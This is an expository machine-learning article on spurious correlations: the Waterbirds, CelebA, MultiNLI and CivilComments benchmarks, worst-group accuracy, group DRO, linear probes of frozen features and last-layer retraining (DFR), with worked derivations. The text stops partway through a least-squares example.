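# Last-layer retraining against spurious correlations, and random-feature models of controlled width

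## Spurious cues, groups and worst-group accuracy

A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in a classifier's training data without determining it. A classifier that relies on such a pattern can have high average accuracy and still fail on examples where the pattern doesn't hold. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a well-known case in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. Remedies range from training the whole network with a different objective to refitting only its last layer on better-chosen data. Refitting only the last layer simplifies the problem to training a linear classifier on fixed features. The same simplification lets researchers vary a model's size and measure how size affects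 reliance on the spurious pattern.

### Waterbirds

Most work on this problem uses Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built to study it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a background of either land (bamboo or broadleaf forest) or water (ocean or natural lake). The classifier has to distinguish waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards) from landbirds (all the other birds). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

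The bird is the core cue, the part of the input that determines the label. The background is the spurious cue: it goes with the label in training but does not determine it. A group is the set of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious cue, so Waterbirds has four of them. The training set holds 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, 4,795 images in all. In the majority groups the cue agrees with the label, and in the minority groups it does not. (Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four counts against the wrong names, with 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues confirm that the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

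A model that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on the other 240, which are all the images in the minority groups.

Ordinary training does little to discourage this. Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, picks the model $w$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

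$$\hat{R}_{\text{ERM}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w;(x_i,y_i)),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on one example. The 240 minority images make up 5% of that average. To see the damage one has to score each group separately and keep the worst result. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, write the worst-group error as

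$$\text{Err}_{\text{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\mid g}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\ell_{0\text{-}1}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the expectation is just the error rate within group $g$. Worst-group accuracy is 100% minus this. The background-only model has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Real networks do better than that, but by less than their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. It reached 97.3% mean accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. Training accuracy did not reveal this gap, because the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land.

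### What the test set measures

Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets of Waterbirds split each class evenly between backgrounds. The test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Sagawa and colleagues did this to get usable estimates for the rare groups. A test set of the same size with the training proportions would contain about 68 waterbirds on land. An accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points when measured on 68 images, compared with about 2 points on 642.

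A plain average over the test set therefore no longer describes accuracy on the training distribution. The background-only model is right on 95% of the training set but would score exactly 50% on the test set. Papers usually correct for this by computing accuracy in each group and averaging the four numbers, weighted by the groups' training proportions, which brings the background-only model back to 95%. Under this convention, the smallest group barely affects the mean. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so raising their accuracy from 60% to 90% raises the mean by about a third of a percentage point.

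Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a validation set would normally be a random sample of the available data, as skewed as the rest, which would make choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy harder and noisier. The Waterbirds validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set but has 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Any method that learns from the validation data therefore gets more minority examples than the training set contains.

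### The other three benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces, and the task is to tell blond hair from non-blond. Gender is the spurious cue, and blond men are about 1% of the training set.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious cue is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which is correlated with contradiction. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that this correlation arises because the crowd workers who wrote such sentences had habits of wording that hint at the label.

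In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or neutral. The spurious cue is the mention of a demographic identity, such as religion, race or gender.

The group sizes below are from *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), except that each landbird group has 2,255 test images, as in *Mind the GAP* (2024), instead of the 2,225 in their table. Only 2,255 is consistent with the test total of 5,794 in *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024).

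| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | landbird, water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird, land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond, female | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | non-blond, male | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | blond, female | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | blond, male | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
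| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| | neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | neutral, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |
| CivilComments | neutral, no identity | 148,186 | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| | neutral, identity | 90,337 | 14,966 | 43,778 |
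| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 | 2,944 | 8,769 |

The cue agrees with the label in the large groups more clearly in Waterbirds than in the other datasets. That description doesn't suit CelebA, where the largest group is non-blond women. A classifier that guessed blond for every woman and non-blond for every man would be right on only 55% of the training set, while one that guessed non-blond for everybody would be right on 85%. The cue is strong evidence only against blond hair, since 98% of the men are non-blond, so relying on it hurts accuracy on blond men. The test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% for this group has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

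CivilComments has two versions. The table shows the one that merges all identities into a single yes-or-no cue. The other, from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), keeps eight identities separate and scores a model on 16 overlapping groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label. On the WILDS version, ERM reaches 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% on the worst group. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable because they are minima over different sets of groups.

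ERM baselines also vary between papers. Kirichenko and colleagues report 74.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, using a ResNet-50 with the same kind of pretraining as Sagawa and colleagues, who reported 60.0%. A gain "over ERM" can therefore be interpreted only alongside the ERM figure from the same experiment.

### Balancing the groups

Minority examples contribute little to the average loss, and upweighting corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by $1/\hat{p}_g$, where $\hat{p}_g$ is its group's share of the training set. On Waterbirds the multipliers are about 1.4 for landbirds on land, 4.5 for waterbirds on water, 26 for landbirds on water and 86 for waterbirds on land. A waterbird on land then weighs as much as 62 landbirds on land, and each group contributes a quarter of the total weight. The background-only model now has a weighted error of 50%, the same as random guessing.

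Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding data. It keeps every example of the smallest group and a random selection of equal size from each of the others. On Waterbirds that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of 4,795 images, or 4.7%, including only 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. On CelebA it leaves 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 of 162,770, or 3.4%. For models large enough to fit every training example, losing this much data does not make subsampling a much worse choice than upweighting, which balances the groups and keeps all the data.

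Both methods fix the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, lets them follow the losses, and trains the whole network to minimize

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(w;(x,y))\big],$$

the average training loss in whichever group currently has the highest. In the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues (2019), each group has a weight that grows when its loss is high. Every training step first updates these weights and then adjusts the network in proportion to them, so effort shifts towards the groups that lag behind.

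The catch is that a large network can drive the loss on every training example to nearly zero. The worst group's training loss is then nearly zero too, and the objective has nothing left to lower. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy from group DRO with standard settings, exactly what ERM got. Only when they kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early, did group DRO pull ahead, to 86.7% and 88.3% respectively. In their fully tuned comparison the worst-group accuracies were:

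| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Mean accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points under group DRO, a modest price on these datasets.

On MultiNLI, upweighting did slightly worse than doing nothing. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, give a reason to be wary of the dataset itself. To estimate how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the spurious cue, they measured how much better an upweighted model predicts the labels of the worst test group than an ERM model does. Waterbirds and CelebA scored clearly above zero and MultiNLI slightly below. Waterbirds and CelebA also passed their check that benchmarks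 with similar scores should rank methods similarly, while MultiNLI failed it. So results on the two image datasets deserve more weight as evidence about spurious cues, but they do not settle which method is best in general. In one set of published results, last-layer retraining on balanced data came first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark.

Group DRO is the resource-intensive option because it requires labelling the group of every training example and training the whole network several times to find settings that work. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that this repeated training may be impractical for large models. For the same number of passes over the data, Group DRO's running time is within 5% of that of ordinary training.

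### The network as features plus a linear layer

Last-layer retraining takes less compute, because it replaces only the last layer of a trained classifier. The layers before it form a feature extractor, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features; a ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. The last layer is linear and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the bias. Retraining discards this layer and freezes the extractor, which means leaving all its weights as training left them. An image's features then stay fixed, so one can compute them once, store them, and fit a new last layer to them as often as one likes. Each fit amounts to logistic regression, a small and well-understood problem.

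A simplified example shows why this might be enough. Suppose the extractor outputs only two numbers. The first, $b$, is a somewhat noisy measure of the bird type, near +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. The second, $s$, is a clean measure of the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. A positive score means "waterbird". If ERM produces the score $b + 3s$, a typical waterbird on land gets 1 − 3 = −2 and is misclassified. If we change the weights to $3b + s$, the same features give 3 − 1 = +2, which is correct. But if the extractor did not output $b$, no choice of weights could distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on the same background.

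This leaves two questions about a linear layer on frozen features. How much can refitting the layer fix, when it can only reweight the features the extractor already supplies? And what happens to accuracy on the worst group when the layer has far more features?

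## Testing whether the frozen features contain the core cue

Refitting the last layer can only help if the features already contain the core cue. In the two-number example, one could see that the extractor supplied $b$, a measure of the bird type. The features of a real network come without names, and information about the bird may be spread over hundreds of them. The usual way to look for it is to fit a simple classifier, known as a probe, to the frozen features and check how well it predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues use logistic regression, in four steps:

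1. Run held-out images through the trained network and store the features that would enter its last layer.
2. Fit logistic regression to these features on a set in which every group has the same number of examples.
3. Measure worst-group accuracy on images that played no part in training the network or fitting the regression. This is the decoded accuracy.
4. Compare it with the accuracy of a network trained and tested on images without the spurious cue, which is about the best one can expect.

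In a balanced set, the background carries no information about the bird, so using it does not help the regression. A classifier that uses only the background cannot exceed 50% accuracy on its worst group. For example, if it answers "waterbird" for 80% of water backgrounds, it is right on 80% of the waterbirds there and only 20% of the landbirds. A decoded worst-group accuracy well above 50% therefore means that the features contain information about the bird.

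Step 3 uses separate data because a classifier's accuracy on the images it was trained on would not show that the frozen features contain the core cue. A balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set has only 4 × 133 = 532 images, and a linear classifier with 2,048 features per image can fit that many almost regardless of their labels.

A probe can decode a cue that the network does not use. With the score $b + 3s$, a probe can recover $b$ easily, yet the network misclassifies waterbirds on land. If the weight on $b$ were zero, the output would not depend on the bird, but the probe would recover $b$ just as well. Testing whether the network uses a cue requires changing the cue in the input and seeing whether the output changes.

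### Waterbirds with the background removed

Kirichenko and colleagues began with a test of that second sort. They used ERM to train three ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird type in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images. They trained a fourth network on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy on normal test images and on the same birds against grey.

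| Training images | Normal test images | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% agreement (balanced) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% agreement | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% agreement | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the "wrong" background, and it did worse than chance on its worst group. With the background removed, it came within 1.5 points of the network trained on birds alone. The same thing happens in the two-number example, where removing the background sets $s$ to zero and the score $b + 3s$ becomes $b$, which has the right sign. The real network's scores were also roughly additive, in that its score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

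The network in the last row was trained on images without backgrounds, yet it got only 75.2% on normal images (middle column), presumably because backgrounds were new to it. So low worst-group accuracy does not always mean that a network has learned the spurious cue.

The network came to rely on whichever cue went with the label, not on backgrounds in particular. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by making the background the label and the bird the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when bird and background agreed in 95% of training images, and 36.1% when they agreed in all of them. Removing the bird raised it to about 93% in both cases.

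The weakness of these experiments is that the network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) ran the decoding test on the same ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 before training it on the Waterbirds training set. The decoded accuracy was already 88.2%, and training on Waterbirds raised it only to 92.9%. Most of the bird information therefore came from ImageNet, so Waterbirds reveals little about what a network learns while a spurious cue is present. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

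### A digit above a harder image

For a test without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20s, which are small image networks, on the Dominoes datasets. Each Dominoes image stacks two smaller images. The top half, a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, is the spurious cue. The bottom half determines the label and is harder to classify. It shows a 7 or a 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). The top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

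At 100% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three datasets because the network classified by the digit whenever the halves disagreed. Decoded accuracy was still high for MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, but much lower for MNIST-CIFAR. At 99% and 95%, decoded accuracy nearly matched the ceiling from step 4 on all three datasets, so a few conflicting examples in training made a large difference.

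Kirichenko and colleagues also tried blacking out the digit, as they had greyed out the background in Waterbirds. This is a weaker test than decoding because the black rectangle can itself affect the prediction. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies on the digit may classify every image with an empty top half as a 1. Its worst-group accuracy would then be near zero even if its features described the bottom half perfectly. Decoding avoids this problem by fitting new weights. High accuracy after removal is still good evidence that the network has the core cue, but low accuracy could mean either that the cue is missing or that the black rectangle has skewed the old last layer's predictions.

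Decoding has the opposite weakness, because the probe itself may learn the task. The regression is fitted to the correct labels, and if the network's features are rich enough, it may solve the task from features unrelated to the core cue. The control is to run the same probe on a network that cannot have learned the core cue. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the digit half alone, then fitted the last layer on the full two-part images. Decoded accuracy was only 61.4% for cars and trucks, but it reached 92.1% for coats and dresses and 92.5% for sevens and nines. Features from a network trained only on zeros and ones were thus enough to tell coats from dresses, probably because a convolutional network applies the same edge and stroke detectors everywhere in the image.

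At 100% correlation, only MNIST-MNIST clearly beat this control, at about 99% against 92%. On MNIST-Fashion and MNIST-CIFAR, decoding did about as well from the network trained on digits alone, so there is no evidence that the network learned anything about clothes or vehicles from the full images. At 99% and 95% correlation, decoding beat the control on every dataset. The origin of the features is irrelevant to someone who only wants a working classifier, but it matters for the claim that ERM learns the core cue in spite of the spurious one. The Dominoes experiments support that claim when the training data include some conflicting examples.

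### Do networks ignore the harder cue?

Two papers from 2020 had given less reason for optimism. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that networks can rely entirely on the simplest predictive cue. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that cue alone. They built images by stacking a digit and a vehicle, each of which predicted the label. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. When they swapped the vehicle halves at random between images, the networks' scores barely changed, even though one of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

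The preference for simple cues held even when it lowered accuracy. On synthetic data where one simple cue allowed 95% accuracy and several complex cues each allowed 100%, fully connected networks used the simple cue and reached only about 95%.

These tests measure whether the network uses the core cue, and at 100% correlation Kirichenko and colleagues found the same thing. In their abstract, they call their findings contrary to this earlier work, but later in the paper they write, more accurately, that the results do not contradict Shah and colleagues. The decoding test also gives no sign that the network learned about vehicles on the combination both groups studied, digits with cars and trucks at 100% correlation. The two groups differ over how far the result generalizes. Shah and colleagues conjectured that extreme simplicity bias helps explain failures on real data. Kirichenko and colleagues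 showed that the core cue becomes decodable once 1% of the training images break the correlation, and real datasets usually contain some such images.

Simplicity bias can also affect the features themselves, at least in theory. Shah and colleagues analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A single threshold on one of the network's inputs separates the classes, while a second input requires two thresholds because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. After training, the weights on the first input are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the second, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and the weights on the second have hardly moved from their starting values.

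Refitting the last layer therefore could not fix such a network when $d$ is large. Only the first input determines whether each unit is on or off. When that input is fixed, every unit's output is a linear function of the second input. Any weighted sum of the units is then also linear in the second input, so it cannot separate a middle band from the regions on either side. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) reaches a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network, which quickly learns the spurious cue while its response to the core cue stays almost at its initial level.

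Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used decoding to compare trained and untrained networks on images that each showed a coloured, textured shape. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable after training, but shape was less decodable from some layers than it had been before training. Networks consistently favoured the cue that was easier to decode before training, so they favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured cue usually remained partly decodable.

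Their other experiment is harder to reconcile with the Dominoes results. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. Half of each string carried an easy cue that a linear classifier could read, and the other half carried a hard cue based on XOR (whether two bits differ), which no linear classifier can compute from the raw bits. The hard cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, yet the network already relied more on the easy cue when that cue agreed only 80% of the time. The hard cue could be reliably decoded only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

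Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core cue is decodable if either the spurious correlation is below 100% or the two cues don't differ too starkly in complexity. The XOR experiment is a counterexample to the first condition, since the hard cue was lost even though the easy one was imperfect. This is probably because the core cue in Dominoes is always right, so using it is the only general way to classify the conflicting training images correctly. In the XOR data neither cue is always right, and with only 256 training examples a network can memorize the exceptions. The encouraging result therefore applies best to tasks like bird recognition, where the core cue almost always predicts the label.

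### Training method and pretrained network

Izmailov and colleagues used the decoding test to check whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO with early stopping. After they refitted the last layer of both models on the same kind of balanced data, it was 91.1% for ERM and 90.0% for group DRO. They repeated the comparison on six image and text datasets, adding upweighting by group or by class where the labels allowed. After refitting, none of these methods beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points.

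Refitting also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on a satellite-image dataset whose test images came from later years than the training images. So group DRO appears to gain most of its advantage by weighting the features better in the last layer, with little change to the features themselves.

This also helps explain why group DRO depends on strong weight penalties and early stopping. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained without a weight penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all settings tried, about 5 points below the best, but the highest after refitting. Networks whose worst-group accuracy had collapsed late in training also recovered with a new last layer, so their features still contained the core cue.

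The pretrained network makes more difference than the training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds, with various architectures and kinds of pretraining, and found that decoded accuracy rose roughly linearly with ordinary mean accuracy. They found the same on CelebA and the satellite images, but not on a set of chest X-rays. ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, reached 94.0% on Waterbirds without training on it and 94.3% after training. On CelebA, training on the target data still raised the best result from 88.3% to 92.2%. ResNet-50s trained from random weights were not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, but the gap was much smaller on CelebA.

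Newer networks extend this trend and also show its limits. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) tested frozen features from DINOv2, a family of vision models pretrained on images without labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy after a balanced refit. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of dog breeds, with backgrounds that change between training and test. The table uses its hard many-to-many version. The MetaShift task is to tell cats from dogs when their surroundings change.

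| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Waterbirds | Spawrious | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 90.4% | 49.9% | 54.5% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 94.0% | 69.7% | 65.9% |
| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 96.4% | 73.9% | 74.2% |

Waterbirds is now close to solved, since even an ordinary probe with no balancing reached 92.8% on the largest model's features, compared with 72.7% on the smallest's. The other two benchmarks leave far more room for improvement. Part of the shortfall there seems to come from information lost when the network summarizes a whole image in one list of numbers. When Rammohan and colleagues cropped each image around the regions where the small model's attention was highest, then computed features from the crops with that same model, the balanced refit's score on Spawrious rose from 49.9% to 64.6%.

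### When the probe misleads

A low decoded accuracy can be the fault of the probe. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty $\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large weights, and Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that this penalty favours some cues over others. Suppose the features vary along independent directions with variances $\lambda_k$, and let $v_k$ be the effect on the score of moving one standard deviation along direction $k$. The penalty then equals

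$$\tau \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

To have the same effect on the score, a direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a weight ten times as large, which makes its L2 penalty 100 times as large. If the background accounts for much of the variation in the features and the bird for little, the regression therefore tends to rely on the background.

Whitening, which rescales every direction to the same variance before the fit, removes this preference. It raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary probe on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without any group labels. It also improved the balanced refit on Waterbirds, though not significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. Whitening takes little compute, so it is a useful check before concluding that the features lack a cue.

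High scores can also mislead, because a linear probe can read almost any smooth quantity from enough random features, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* In their simulation, about 100 outputs of an untrained network were enough to recover two hidden coordinates as well as a trained network did. They then probed DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The probe explained 88% of the variance in position with the pretrained network and 33% with the same architecture and random weights. When they tuned the probe's penalty by cross-validation, the untrained figure doubled to 66%. Carrying over a badly chosen penalty to the untrained control therefore makes the trained network look better than it is.

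They also ran the regression in reverse, predicting the features from the positions. The positions explained only 18% of the variance in DINOv3's features, compared with 2% for a network with random weights. So a cue can be easy to decode and still account for little of the variance in the features, which is when a penalized refit has the most trouble.

The same questions arise in work on language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the right value in 73.9% of trials where the model had given the wrong one of several candidates. That was 37 times the rate expected by chance, so the paper describes the information as "present but not used". *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) interprets a similar finding more cautiously. Its probes recovered correct answers to sums that the model got wrong, but a probe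 that can read the two operands might learn to do the arithmetic itself.

A partial control is to give a second classifier the same text without the model's hidden states. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used this control for probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probes got all three aspects of the prediction right 60.45% of the time, compared with 38.64% for the best text-only classifier. The gap was much smaller on ordinary queries, at 94.02% against 85.98%. Misleading examples separate the two explanations better, for the same reason that worst-group accuracy is more informative than the mean.

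None of these probes tests whether a model uses the information in its features. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Confidence Without Cause* by changing one irrelevant detail in a physics problem, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They used algebra software to verify that each change left the answer the same, then measured how far the model's probability for the correct answer fell. It fell by a factor of at least 1.65 in half of the 140 sets of problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, and in 22.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Qwen, this sometimes happened while every written answer stayed correct.

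To locate the cause, Mishra and colleagues disabled four of Qwen's attention heads, the components that move information between words. This cancelled the effect in 20 strongly affected sets of problems, whereas random changes of equal size removed about 2% of it. Yet a linear probe trained to identify the value of the irrelevant detail in a prompt scored 0.532, close to chance, so a linear probe can also miss a cue that affects the output.

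## Retraining the last layer on group-balanced data

The probe trained on group-balanced data to test whether a network's features contain the core cue can also serve as the network's new last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this method deep feature reweighting (DFR).

Researchers had already refitted classifiers on frozen features for related problems. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, did so to help with rare classes. On a version of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class, they refitted the last layer while sampling every class equally often, which raised accuracy on the classes with fewer than 20 images from 7.7% to 27.0%. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, refitted the last layer on training data after subsampling the larger groups.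 Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, worked at the same time as Kirichenko and colleagues on domain shift, where the test images come from a source that is absent from the training data. Refitting the last layer with examples from the new source usually worked about as well as training the whole network with them.

DFR balances groups, as Menon and colleagues did, but refits the last layer on held-out examples. Balancing only the classes would not be enough, because a set with equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds can still have nearly all the waterbirds on water. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied Kang and colleagues' class-balancing method to Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 74.5%, no better than ERM.

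### The procedure

DFR needs a retraining set with a group label for every example. Kirichenko and colleagues used the validation set of each benchmark and proceeded as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the training set with ERM, without group labels or upweighting.
2. Run each validation example through the network once and store its features. Shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
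3. Split the validation set in half to choose a penalty strength $\lambda$. In the first half, keep the whole smallest group and subsample the others to match. Fit an L1-penalized logistic regression to this balanced set for each candidate $\lambda$, and choose the value with the highest worst-group accuracy on the second half.
4. Return to the full validation set, draw ten balanced subsamples in the same way, and fit the regression to each of them with the chosen $\lambda$.
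5. Average the ten sets of weights and use the result as the new last layer.

With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the fit to the $k$-th balanced subsample $B_k$ is

$$(w_k, c_k) = \arg\min_{w,\,c}\; \sum_{i \in B_k} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i\,(w^\top \phi(x_i) + c)}\right) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j| ,$$

where $c$ is the bias and $d$ is the number of features. The new layer uses the averages

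$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k, \qquad \bar{c} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} c_k .$$

Group labels are used only to choose the examples in $B_k$ and do not appear in the objective, so the finished classifier does not need them for new images.

The second term of the objective is the L1 penalty. On Waterbirds, the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 outnumber the 532 images in each $B_k$ almost four to one, so many different sets of weights fit the images perfectly, and most of them rely partly on chance patterns. The L1 penalty favours solutions that use few features. It adds $\lambda$ to the objective per unit of weight, however small the weight is, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the loss at a rate greater than $\lambda$. A squared penalty adds almost nothing near zero, so it tends to leave every feature with a small nonzero weight.

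Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ between 1 and 100 (their software takes the inverse, from 1 down to 0.01). With 532 balanced examples and all weights at zero, giving a feature some weight lowers the loss at a rate of 266 times its correlation with the label. The first feature enters only if this rate exceeds $\lambda$, which requires a correlation of at least 0.04 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.38 at $\lambda = 100$. In a sample of this size, a feature unrelated to the label typically has a correlation of around 0.04 by chance, so the stronger penalties exclude most such features.

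The L1 penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA. The penalty matters less when the retraining set is large. In their ImageNet experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues used a squared penalty with tens of thousands of images and no penalty with more than a million.

Averaging makes up for some of the data that subsampling discards. Scores are linear in the weights, so averaging the ten classifiers' weights is the same as averaging their scores, and the result is still a single linear layer. On Waterbirds, the ten subsamples together contain about 96% of the validation set's landbirds on land. On CelebA they contain only about 19% of the non-blond women, because each subsample takes 182 of 8,535. Even so, averaging three fits on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy from 85% to 88.6%, and further fits added little. All ten fits share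 the same examples from the smallest group, so averaging cannot reduce the error from having so few of them.

### Why balancing changes the weights

A small example shows what the refit does. Take again a bird measure $b$ and a background measure $s$, this time with explicit noise. Let $y$ be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, in equal numbers, and let $a$ be +1 for water and −1 for land, with $a = y$ in 95% of images. Then let

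$$b = y + \text{noise of variance } 1, \qquad s = a + \text{noise of variance } 0.01 .$$

The background measure is much cleaner than the bird measure. Least squares, which is easier to solve by hand than logistic regression, chooses the weights that minimize $\mathbb{E}[(y - w_b b - w_s s)^2]$. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[b^2]\,w_b + \mathbb{E}[bs]\,w_s &= \mathbb{E}[by],\\
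\mathbb{E}[bs]\,w_b + \mathbb{E}[s^2]\,w_s &= \mathbb{E}[sy].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[b^2] = 2$, $\mathbb{E}[s^2] = 1.01$ and $\mathbb{E}[by] = 1$. The other two terms, $\mathbb{E}[bs]$ and $\mathbb{E}[sy]$, both equal $\mathbb{E}[ay] = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. The equations become

$$\begin{aligned}
2\,w_b + 0.9\,w_s &= 1,\\
0.9\,w_b + 1.01\,w_s &= 0.9,
\end{aligned}$$

with the solution $w_b \approx 0.17$ and $w_s \approx 0.74$. A waterbird on land has an average score of 0.17 − 0.74, or about −0.58 before rounding, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Fewer than one in a thousand gets a positive score, so nearly every minority example is misclassified. Nearly every majority example is classified correctly, so average accuracy is about 95%.

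In a balanced set, $a$ agrees with $y$ half the time, so $\mathbb{E}[ay] = 0$ and the equations separate:

$$2\,w_b = 1, \qquad 1.01\,w_s = 0 .$$

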